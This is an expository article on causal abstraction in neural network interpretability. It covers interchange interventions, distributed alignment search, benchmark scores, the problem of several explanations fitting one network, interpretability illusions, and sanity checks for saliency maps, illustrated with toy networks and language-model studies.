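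No other interpretation of u1 and u2 would make the hypothesis fit network B. The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give u1 = u2 = 0, and the output depends only on these two units. Any intervention on them that uses the same source for both base inputs must therefore produce the same output for both. But with source (0, 0, 0), the hypothesis predicts 0 for the first base and 1 for the second.

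Network B passes every test of its own logic, which is "compute a OR c and b OR c, then join them with AND". For these tests, we match the first variable to u1 and the second to u2, and treat a silent unit as "true". Network A fails at least one test of this logic whichever units we choose, so the procedure distinguishes the two networks.

### Correct on every input, wrong inside

A network can also fail a test of logic that looks almost identical to its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with two yes/no inputs, x and y:

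- H1 = 0.45x + 0.05y
- H2 = 0.05x + 0.5y

The output is "true" if H1 + H2 is greater than 1. The sum exceeds 1 only when x and y are both 1, which gives 1.05, so the network computes "x AND y" correctly on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that H1 stores x, H2 stores y, and the last step combines them.

Suppose we copy H1 from the source (1, 0) into the base (1, 1). The value of x is 1 in both, so the hypothesis predicts that the output stays "true". But H1 drops from 0.5 to 0.45, the sum becomes exactly 1, and the output flips to "false". This happens because H1 also carries a trace of y, without which the sum doesn't exceed the threshold. Six of the 32 tests (16 for each unit) fail for this reason, so the accuracy is 81.25%.

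The hypothesis is a claim about how the parts work separately, so it can only be tested by setting them independently, even to values that never occur together on a real input, such as H1 = 0.45 and H2 = 0.55. The failure therefore counts against the hypothesis even if it is irrelevant to how the network behaves in use.

### An early study of a language model

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The task, called MQNLI, uses computer-generated pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, while a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, got 46.3%. Both had scored above 99% in training.

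The proposed logic was a tree that first computes how matching words are related, then uses the results to relate the phrases that contain them, and continues up to the whole sentences. The researchers tested one branch at a time, such as the relation between the two object phrases. For each candidate location in the network, they took 1,000 examples and ran all one million ordered pairs.

They did not expect perfect agreement, so they looked for the largest group of examples in which every intervention worked in both directions. They found a sizeable group in BERT for almost every branch, and a much smaller one in the BiLSTM. The best location for the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's adjective. Classifiers trained to read the same relation from the network's values succeeded at nearly every location, but interchange interventions succeeded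 at only a few. The information was therefore present at most locations where the network did not use it in the way the hypothesis requires.

BERT's training included the correct relations for the smaller phrases, which helped it find the tree. Without them, its test accuracy fell to 54.5%. But the BiLSTM had the same help and did not learn the structure, so the result still shows a difference between the two networks.

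### Directions instead of single units

The early studies assumed that each variable has its own set of units. A network may instead spread a variable over many units, each of which also helps to store others. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network for "x AND y". Its hidden units are

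- H1 = 0.94x − 0.34y
- H2 = 0.34x + 0.94y

and it outputs "true" if H1 + H2 is above 1.8. The numbers are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input plane turned by that angle.

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying x should change the output to "true". Copying H1 gives a sum of only about 1.54, so the test fails. But if we first rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly x and y. Copying the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives the right answer for every pair. The network stores x and y separately, but along directions that don't line up with its units.

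Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of directions the variable may occupy, and the search starts from random ones. For each training pair, it copies the source's values along these directions into the base run:

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here h is the list of values in the layer, and P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. The search adjusts these directions to reduce the error between the network's output and the hypothesis's prediction, while the network's weights stay fixed. Because the search uses the predictions as its targets, the hypothesis should be judged by its accuracy on pairs the search hasn't seen.

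Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that receives four items and decides whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". They found directions for both intermediate comparisons with 100% accuracy. They also tested a language model that judges whether replacing one word with another, such as "dog" with "mammal", preserves the truth of a sentence. They hypothesized that the model computes a yes/no variable for whether one word implies the other, and again reached 100% accuracy.

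The two perfect scores meant different things. The researchers could not break the small network's stored comparisons down into the separate items, but they could break the language model's supposed yes/no variable down into the identities of the two words. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the test could not show whether the model had already computed that relation.

The original method requires a separate search for the right number of directions, which takes a lot of computation in large models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the number along with the directions, and used it on the language model Alpaca. The number of searches then no longer depends on the size of the layer, only on how many variables the hypothesis has.

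### The general theory

All these tests are special cases of one definition. Let τ be a translation from the network's values into those of the small model, such as "h1 = 1 means that S is true". The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention that τ can translate,

τ(network after the intervention) = small model after the translated intervention

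In other words, intervening in the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening in the small model.

If "every intervention" includes values that a network never produces, the definition is stricter than the interchange test. Suppose we set both h1 and h2 in network A to 0.3. Their sum is 0.6, so the output is 1, although each unit is closer to 0 than to 1. No translation that maps each unit separately can make network A behave like OR for all possible values. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because they set each part only to values it takes on some real input.

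*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) extends the theory from fixing a variable's value to changing the equation that computes it. It also allows for degrees of faithfulness and describes many other methods, including mediation analysis and activation patching, in the same terms. This makes the methods easier to compare, but does not show that any particular explanation is correct.

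In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) restate the definition in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine, and propose a stronger version. The stronger version requires each equation of the small model to match its own piece of the network, as "a AND b" matches the arithmetic of h1 in network A. They leave open how often this holds in typical cases.

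### Training a network to follow a chosen logic

Researchers can also train a network to follow a proposed logic, rather than search for one in a finished network. Geiger and colleagues call their method interchange intervention training. For each pair of inputs, it performs the interchange intervention in the small model and uses the result as the correct answer for the same intervention in the network. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, as in ordinary training. It traces the error back through both the base run and the source run, so weights before the matched part receive a correction from each.

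If the error reaches zero, the small model is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. Accuracy can reach 100% before that, because each output only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. In the "x AND y" example with 81.25% accuracy, a single update raised the weight of x in H1 from 0.45 to about 0.50 and made similar small changes elsewhere, after which all 32 tests passed.

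A larger experiment used images of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. For example, a digit from 0 to 3 points to the top right. The training images left out certain digits in certain cells, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the top right, to test whether the network had learned the general rule. The small model identifies each digit separately, then uses the top-left one to select the answer.

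| Training method | Correct answers on test images | Interchange intervention accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by swapping cells | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, copying within and between cells | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange, copying within the same cell only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Training on interventions within the same cell (last row) produced 99.5% interchange accuracy on the training images, but the network failed almost completely on the test images. The success in the third row came from copying between cells, which can put the internal values for a 2, for example, in a position where no training image had a 2. Swapping cells in the images has nearly the same effect. The experiment therefore shows that causal knowledge can make up for gaps in the data, but not that a network with the right internal structure will automatically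 generalise.

The results on MQNLI show more clearly that a network can answer correctly without following the proposed logic. After training on extra sentence pairs, BERT answered almost perfectly, but its interchange accuracy for that logic was very low. With interchange intervention training, its task accuracy and interchange accuracy were both close to 100%, provided that the matched part of the network was in the sixth layer or later. A developer who wants a network to follow the proposed logic therefore has to train it to do so.

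The method was less successful at teaching a network to carry out commands in a simulated grid. When the test required walking in a direction absent from training, the network produced exactly the right action sequence in 0% of cases after ordinary training and 0.3% after interchange training. The figure rose to 14.7% when interchange training was combined with training the matched units to predict the variables' values.

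### Scores on a shared benchmark

Until recently, most researchers chose their own tasks and measures, so their accuracy figures were hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with fixed models, hypotheses and pairs of inputs. It uses only inputs that the model answers correctly, because the hypotheses describe how to get the right answer.

One hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers as children learn to, by carrying the one. Suppose the base is 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Another hypothesis is that a model answers a multiple-choice question by first finding the position of the right option and then looking up its letter. Researchers also test whether a model stores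 facts about a city separately, so that they can change the city's continent without changing its language.

The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, at the best layer for each method. For "selected units", the researchers trained a filter to choose which units to copy. Sparse autoencoders re-express a layer's values as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers used the same kind of filter to choose among these features.

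| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Selected units | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole layer at one position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, questions about colours | 91% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 84% | 82% | 67% | 72% |
| Continent of a city | 83% | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| Country of a city | 64% | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| Carry in addition | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% |

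Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it is the only one of these methods that builds its directions from the hypothesis. It is more surprising that sparse autoencoder features, which researchers developed specifically to find meaningful parts of a network, did no better than plain units.

The evidence is fairly strong for the position of the answer but weak for the carry. In Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google, the carry results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that straight directions can't capture. A low score can mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that its variables were matched to the network incorrectly.

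Later in 2025, a team in a competition based on the benchmark tried more flexible matches by adding nonlinear functions to the training of distributed alignment search (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). This raised the best score for a city's country in Llama from 64% to 79%, and for its language from 70% to 79%. With the simpler of the team's two methods, the score for the carry stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions can find variables that the model doesn't contain, and there are proofs that sufficiently flexible matching can fit almost any hypothesis. The higher scores therefore need further checks before they count as evidence of better explanations.

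### Finding where a hypothesis holds

A score of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and useless for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by returning to the idea of groups of inputs in which every intervention works. They build a graph in which each input is a point, and connect two inputs if the interchange interventions between them agree with the hypothesis in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

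Their first test uses a much larger network, trained to compute the same function as networks A and B. They trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 to judge whether (o1 AND o2) OR o3 is true, where o1, o2 and o3 each state that two items in a list are equal or different. The training rewarded only correct answers, so the network could have learned the logic of either A or B. It reached 99.7% accuracy.

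Li and colleagues began with a deliberately crude hypothesis with no intermediate steps, only the final answer. Using distributed alignment search, they found a location in the seventh layer that seemed to store this answer, with about 78% accuracy. The inputs split into two groups according to whether "o1 AND o2" was true or false.

A location that stores only o3 explains this split. When "o1 AND o2" is false, the answer is the same as o3, so the location appears to store the answer. When "o1 AND o2" is true, the answer is always "true", and copying o3 can't change it. The tests fail only for some pairs that mix the groups. If each of the three statements is true half the time, such a location would score 81%, close to the observed figure.

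The researchers therefore added "o1 AND o2" to the hypothesis as a separate variable, and found another location that matched it almost perfectly. When they repeated the process at an earlier location, they were able to separate o1 from o2. They concluded that the network computes the AND first and then the OR, as network A does. The near-perfect match is good evidence for this, because network B has no location where "a AND b" would pass these tests.

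In a second experiment, the model Gemma 2 was given ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that it finds the position of the right statement and retrieves the answer from there. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well when the question was about one of the first three statements or the last one, and poorly for those in between. Selecting inputs by these positions alone gave an interchange accuracy of 90%, and a classifier that used the model's internal features raised this to 98%.

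High accuracy within a group can also be trivial. Li and colleagues tried to isolate directions for a city's language in Llama 3.1 and got an overall accuracy of only 14.3%. In the graph, cities formed two groups, one mostly English-speaking and the other mostly Spanish-speaking, each with an accuracy of about 98%. But swaps within a group mostly replace a language with itself, which should leave the answer unchanged, so the high accuracy mainly shows that the intervention does no damage. The researchers conclude that the directions do not capture language in general.

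The method needs a starting hypothesis, and most of its tests so far involve one variable at a time. It is more useful for repairing an explanation than for finding one from scratch, although in the logic task the starting hypothesis was only the final answer.

### How precise an accuracy figure is

Most accuracy figures come from a sample of pairs, and a different sample would give a slightly different result. Asiaee shows how to attach a margin of error. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with 95% confidence the true accuracy lies within

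√(ln(40) / 2n)

of the measured one. For 1,000 tests, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. For 5,000 tests, a simple margin that stays valid at every check is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 when the number of tests is fixed in advance. Asiaee narrows the wider margin with a method based on betting. For each possible value of the true accuracy, a computer places imaginary bets that would be fair if that value were correct. The chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 in a fair game is at most 5%, so the researcher can rule out any value whose bets reach that multiple.

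Asiaee tried this on simplified copies of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each copy kept some of the 512 units in one layer, or merged them. Each test picked some of the kept units at random and replaced their values in one image's run with their values from another's. It did this in both the copy and the original, then checked whether the two networks still agreed. For one copy with 256 units, the betting method needed 64 tests to establish an accuracy of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

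The result depended on how many units each test replaced. When each kept unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, this copy was 99% accurate. When the chance was 50%, its accuracy fell to 69%, and none of the simplified copies could be shown to reach 90%. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the researcher states which interventions it covers.

Margins also matter when comparing explanations, because a difference smaller than the margin could be chance. Two of the simplified copies differed by 3.3 points when Asiaee tested them on the same interventions. The simpler method gave a margin of 6.7 points, so the difference could have been chance, but the betting method reduced the margin to 1.6, which is less than the difference. Researchers can also concentrate their tests on likely failures, as long as they give those tests less weight in the average. This helps them find counterexamples,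 but confirming the high accuracy of the copy above took 131 tests instead of 64.

Some of the benchmark comparisons use small samples. MIB's questions about colours have two test sets of only 50 questions each, and the basic formula gives a margin of error of 19 points for 50 independent tests. On these questions, the competition's curved functions raised Llama's best score for the position of the answer from 91% to 94%, a gain too small to show that they work better there.

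## When several causal explanations fit the same network

More than one explanation of a network can pass every interchange intervention. An explanation is identifiable only if the available evidence rules out the others. For networks A and B, we could rule out the wrong logic by trying every way of matching variables to units. Nobody can do that for a large network, so the main objection to causal accounts of inner logic is that conflicting accounts may pass the same tests.

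### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues exhaustively searched very small networks to test how often several causal explanations fit the same one. Their main example network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

One search started from circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections. It ran every circuit as a separate network and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. It then listed every way of reading the units in each remaining circuit as logic gates. The search found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. The other search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for units that matched their intermediate steps with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. It found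 matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on up to four gates at once lowered the counts but did not remove the problem. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

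A full listing for one XOR network gives 24 readings of the same circuit. One unit has a high value when both inputs are 0, a middle value when exactly one is 1, and a low value when both are 1. The unit means "not both" if we draw the line between low and middle, and "neither" if we draw it between middle and high. The other units allow similar choices, which together produce the 24 readings.

The counts overstate the disagreement, however. In the same network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR passed the interchange tests. Two are "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none", which are the same formula with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate steps. The other two compute XOR in this way and then add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may carry out a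 step twice.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

These searches matched variables to units. Distributed alignment search also allows directions that run across several units, and the definition of causal abstraction allows curved matches too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the matching can use any reversible function of a layer's values, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

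- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same values in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of values leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

Network B fails the second condition, because its two alarms are silent both on (1, 1, 0) and on (0, 0, 1). This is why no match could make it fit network A's logic. But suppose we add a third unit, u3 = a + 2b + 4c, which the output ignores. This unit gives each input its own number from 0 to 7. Network B can now pass all 64 tests of "compute S = a AND b, then output S OR c":

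1. Re-code the layer's values on input number n as (n, n, 0). Let the first entry stand for S, which we can work out from the input's number.
2. To intervene, copy the first entry from source s into base r. The result is (s, r, 0).
3. If s and r differ, no input ever produces this code, so we can choose which unit values it stands for. Choose u1 = u2 = 0 if the hypothesis predicts an output of 1, and u1 = 1, u2 = 0 if it predicts 0.
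4. Set u3 to 8 + 8s + r, so that every code stands for different unit values and the re-coding remains reversible.

Network B still computes its output from the two alarms. The match succeeds because we wrote the right answers into the re-coding. The general proof does the same for each layer in turn. This is always possible because even an infinite list of inputs leaves almost all of a layer's possible values unused.

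The theorem shows only that such a match exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find matches by training. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their hypothesis was that a model first computes the order of the names and then uses it to choose the answer. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest had learned the task. Yet with flexible matching, interchange accuracy reached 100% in untrained models of every size.

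A model with random weights does not follow an algorithm for a task it cannot do, so the solution must have come from the matching function. The theorem assumes correct outputs, so it does not cover these models, but the experiment shows that the problem occurs in them too.

Other results suggest ways to detect misleading matches. Matching with straight directions came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-weight model, and its accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own success at the task. Flexible matches failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the matching function's training, so testing on new material can expose a match that has only memorised answers. One hypothesis about a small network that compares items stayed near 50% accuracy under every kind of matching, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a matching function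 that was too small. Both failures show that flexible matching is less powerful in practice than in theory.

### Directions that create the effect they seem to find

Straight directions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that returns its input x unchanged:

- h1 = x
- h2 = 0
- h3 = x
- output = 2 × h2 + h3

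The unit h1 is disconnected because the output does not depend on it. h2 is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only h3 carries the input to the output.

Suppose we copy values from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1, but only along the diagonal direction halfway between h1 and h2. The two runs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, so copying along the diagonal adds 2 to each and changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The variation in h1, which is disconnected from the output, thus activates h2, which was dormant. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied h3.

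Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences about Mary and John like those in the studies of backup heads. Earlier research had found that certain attention heads signal the position of the right name, and that the MLP layer after them contributes little. But distributed alignment search found a direction in that layer that seemed to carry the signal. The table shows how much the right name's lead over the wrong one fell when the researchers copied values between sentences with the names in opposite order.

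| What the researchers copied | Average reduction in the lead |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the layer's output. Removing the disconnected part of the direction found in this layer eliminated most of the direction's effect. The direction found in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output, passed the same check. Distributed alignment search can therefore find genuine directions, but its accuracy score alone doesn't distinguish them from illusory ones.

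In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network supports their first point. As Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, we could rotate its axes so that the diagonal becomes the working direction, and the other two directions become disconnected and dormant. h3 is the real carrier only if we treat h1, h2 and h3 as the natural parts. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss, because a similar rotation would have to mix values from separate components, and because copying the whole MLP layer did not weaken the model's preference for the right name.

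Méloux and colleagues point to another argument in the reply, that such directions still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. That is enough for someone who wants to steer the model, but not for someone who wants to know how it reaches its answer when nobody intervenes.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, revised November 2026) treats all these cases as one statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

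The paper proposes to treat an explanation as an estimate. A researcher first chooses a set of causal questions about the network, a class of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The expected error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

An explanation's interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e), where L(e) is its expected error, if the questions are equally likely interchange interventions and D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest expected error. If several tie for the lowest, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

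Several causal explanations can fit the same network because of underspecification or overdetermination. Underspecification means that many different explanations fit the same observations. It mainly affects methods that predict something from a network's inputs or internal values, and the main remedy is to allow fewer explanations. Overdetermination mainly affects methods that ablate or replace parts of the network, and the main remedy is to ask more causal questions.

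Network A becomes the paper's example of overdetermination if we use only inputs in which a, b and c are equal. Both h1 and h2 then copy the input, and either is enough to produce the right output. Suppose an explanation lists the units that matter, and we test it by setting the others to 0. The lists {h1}, {h2} and {h1, h2} all pass. Preferring the shortest list still leaves a tie between {h1} and {h2}, and no rule that treats the two units alike can break it.

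More interventions can rule out some of these explanations. If the input is all zeros and we force h1 to 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation {h2} implies that h1 doesn't matter, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing h2 to 1 rules out {h1} in the same way, which leaves only {h1, h2}.

The paper also recommends comparing each result with results from networks whose weights are random. If k out of n random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

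p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. In one experiment, classifiers predicted from BERT's internal values whether a film review was positive. They beat random guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Classifiers for parts of speech beat those trained on the randomised versions only in the middle layers. The last layers of a Pythia model encoded the locations of places better than randomised versions, although the model's initial word representations already contained much of this information.

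These experiments all used classifiers, but the same comparison with random networks would flag the flexible matches of Sutter and colleagues, where untrained models reached 100%. The paper itself calls beating random networks a low bar. It shows that an explanation reflects something the network learned, but a rival explanation may beat them by just as much.

### Narrowing the choice

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues does not apply if researchers allow only single units or straight directions. But this restriction assumes that networks store information that way, which may be wrong. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Several straight directions together can hold a circle or a helix, so this evidence does not rule out straight directions, but a match that allows only one direction per variable could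 miss these shapes. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a match can be before it is too flexible. Researchers who train classifiers on internal values had the same debate earlier and never settled it.

Asking more causal questions is a safer remedy because, if some allowed explanation answers them all correctly, further questions can only rule out other explanations. We knew which interventions would separate the candidates in network A, but in a large network, backups may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

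Preferring simpler explanations does not always settle which one to choose. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one candidate. They also doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more unit.

A realist may reply that causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, so every explanation that meets the definition is true, however many there are. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" answers that finding the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. This answer assumes that there is only one true algorithm, but a network can have true descriptions at several levels of detail, and it can carry out the same step in two places. Two explanations conflict only if they predict different results for the same intervention, and researchers can then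 run that intervention to choose between them.

The realist's definition still needs a limit on matching. Without one, network B, with its extra unit, would count as implementing network A's logic, and saying that a network implements an algorithm would mean little more than that it gives the right outputs.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

If many circuits pass because they are versions of the same mechanism, non-uniqueness is less worrying. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D ... A B C". The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word or word fragment occurs in the training data. For each band and a mixed control group, they ran an automatic circuit search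 three times per model, which produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from different word-frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare words were larger, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models process rare and common words differently. Connections found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Researchers could also swap internal values between bands without changing the results. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits that did the same job.

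This is probably because the search removes connections one at a time. When several connections can replace each other, small differences in the data determine which ones it keeps.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuit tests correctly found two mechanisms. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave the same result as the copying task.

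How researchers evaluate a circuit can hide the problem. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

These findings weaken the case that thousands of circuits imply thousands of mechanisms. They do not identify the algorithm that the shared mechanism follows, so they do not settle which logical account of the same circuit is correct. The tests also did not examine differences between word positions or between features within a component.

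### Checking the measures on known systems

Measures can also be tested on systems where the right explanation is already known. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a logic circuit, an old computer processor, and a transformer with weights set by a program to rank the items in a list. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level explanation, matched its variables to the detailed simulation by hand, and then created incorrect versions.

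Measures that compare only outputs, statistical patterns or stored information did not reliably distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones. Causal measures did better, but interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of six deliberately subtle errors. This measure checks only the output, so an explanation can get intermediate steps wrong and still score 100%.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose the causal abstraction error, which is the average difference, over many interventions, between the values the explanation predicts and the values translated from the detailed system. The comparison can include intermediate variables as well as outputs, and an intervention can set several variables at once. The parts the explanation leaves out are also disturbed, to check that they have no influence.

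Suppose b is always 0 in network A and, according to an explanation, the output simply copies c through h2. Because b is always 0, h1 is too, so every interchange intervention on h2 gives the predicted result. But changing h1 directly can change the output, which contradicts the explanation's implication that h1 has no influence.

The new measure detected all six errors, while versions without the disturbance step missed two. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough. Rare errors take more interventions to find. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of the inputs, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p, regardless of the network's depth or width.

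The disturbance step has a drawback, because it can force parts of a network to values they never take in use. In the example above, h1 is never active when b is 0, so the measure penalises the explanation for an influence that plays no role on those inputs. In one of the six experiments, the step also made a correct explanation look worse and the incorrect one harder to detect.

The researchers supplied every match by hand, so the study shows how well the measures work for evaluating a given explanation, not for guiding a search for one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure alone does not rule out a match made complicated enough to pass. Matching each variable to its own separate group of units makes such a match harder to construct, but not impossible.

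## How far saliency explanations depend on the prediction

A causal abstraction predicts the results of interventions, so researchers can test it by intervening. A saliency map makes no such predictions, so there is much less to check. Some researchers have therefore treated the map as an outcome. They change something that might cause it, such as the network's weights or training, and see whether the map and the network's prediction change together.

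### Maps from randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests of this kind. The simplest method they tested is the gradient, which scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the network's score for a class. For a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. Most other methods modify the gradient:

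- SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image.
- Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a blank image and multiplies the result by the pixel values.
- Guided Backpropagation traces it back through the network and discards negative values on the way.
- Grad-CAM uses it to weight the filters of the last convolutional layer, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Guided Backpropagation map.

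In the first test, the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the saliency maps after each step. In the second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network can only guess on new images, so if its map looks the same as one from a network trained on the correct labels, the map cannot reflect a real relationship between images and labels.

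The gradient and Grad-CAM changed under both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which both alter the gradient on its way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. In tests on images, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that don't alter the gradient in this way were sensitive to random weights. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible because the method multiplies by the pixel values, whatever the weights are. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores also stayed similar, but when the researchers included the sign of each score, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

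Maps from the methods that failed look much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in an untrained network with one small random filter, ReLU units and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out in the map.

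Failing the test is strong evidence that a map doesn't describe what a network has learned, but passing is only weak evidence that it does, because a map of pure noise would also pass if the noise depended on the weights. Whether a map fails can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.

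Randomising the weights is also a very large intervention, so it shows whether a map depends on the weights at all, but not whether a moderate change in the prediction comes with a matching change in the map.

### Training settings as the treatment

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, measured this with treatment effects. The core of their causal graph has four variables: the training settings H, the input X, the prediction Y and the explanation E. The settings, also known as hyperparameters, are choices that people make before training, such as how strongly each example adjusts the weights. The arrows are

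- H → Y and X → Y, because the trained network computes the prediction from the input
- H → E and X → E, because the saliency method uses the same network and the same input
- Y → E, which is the link in question

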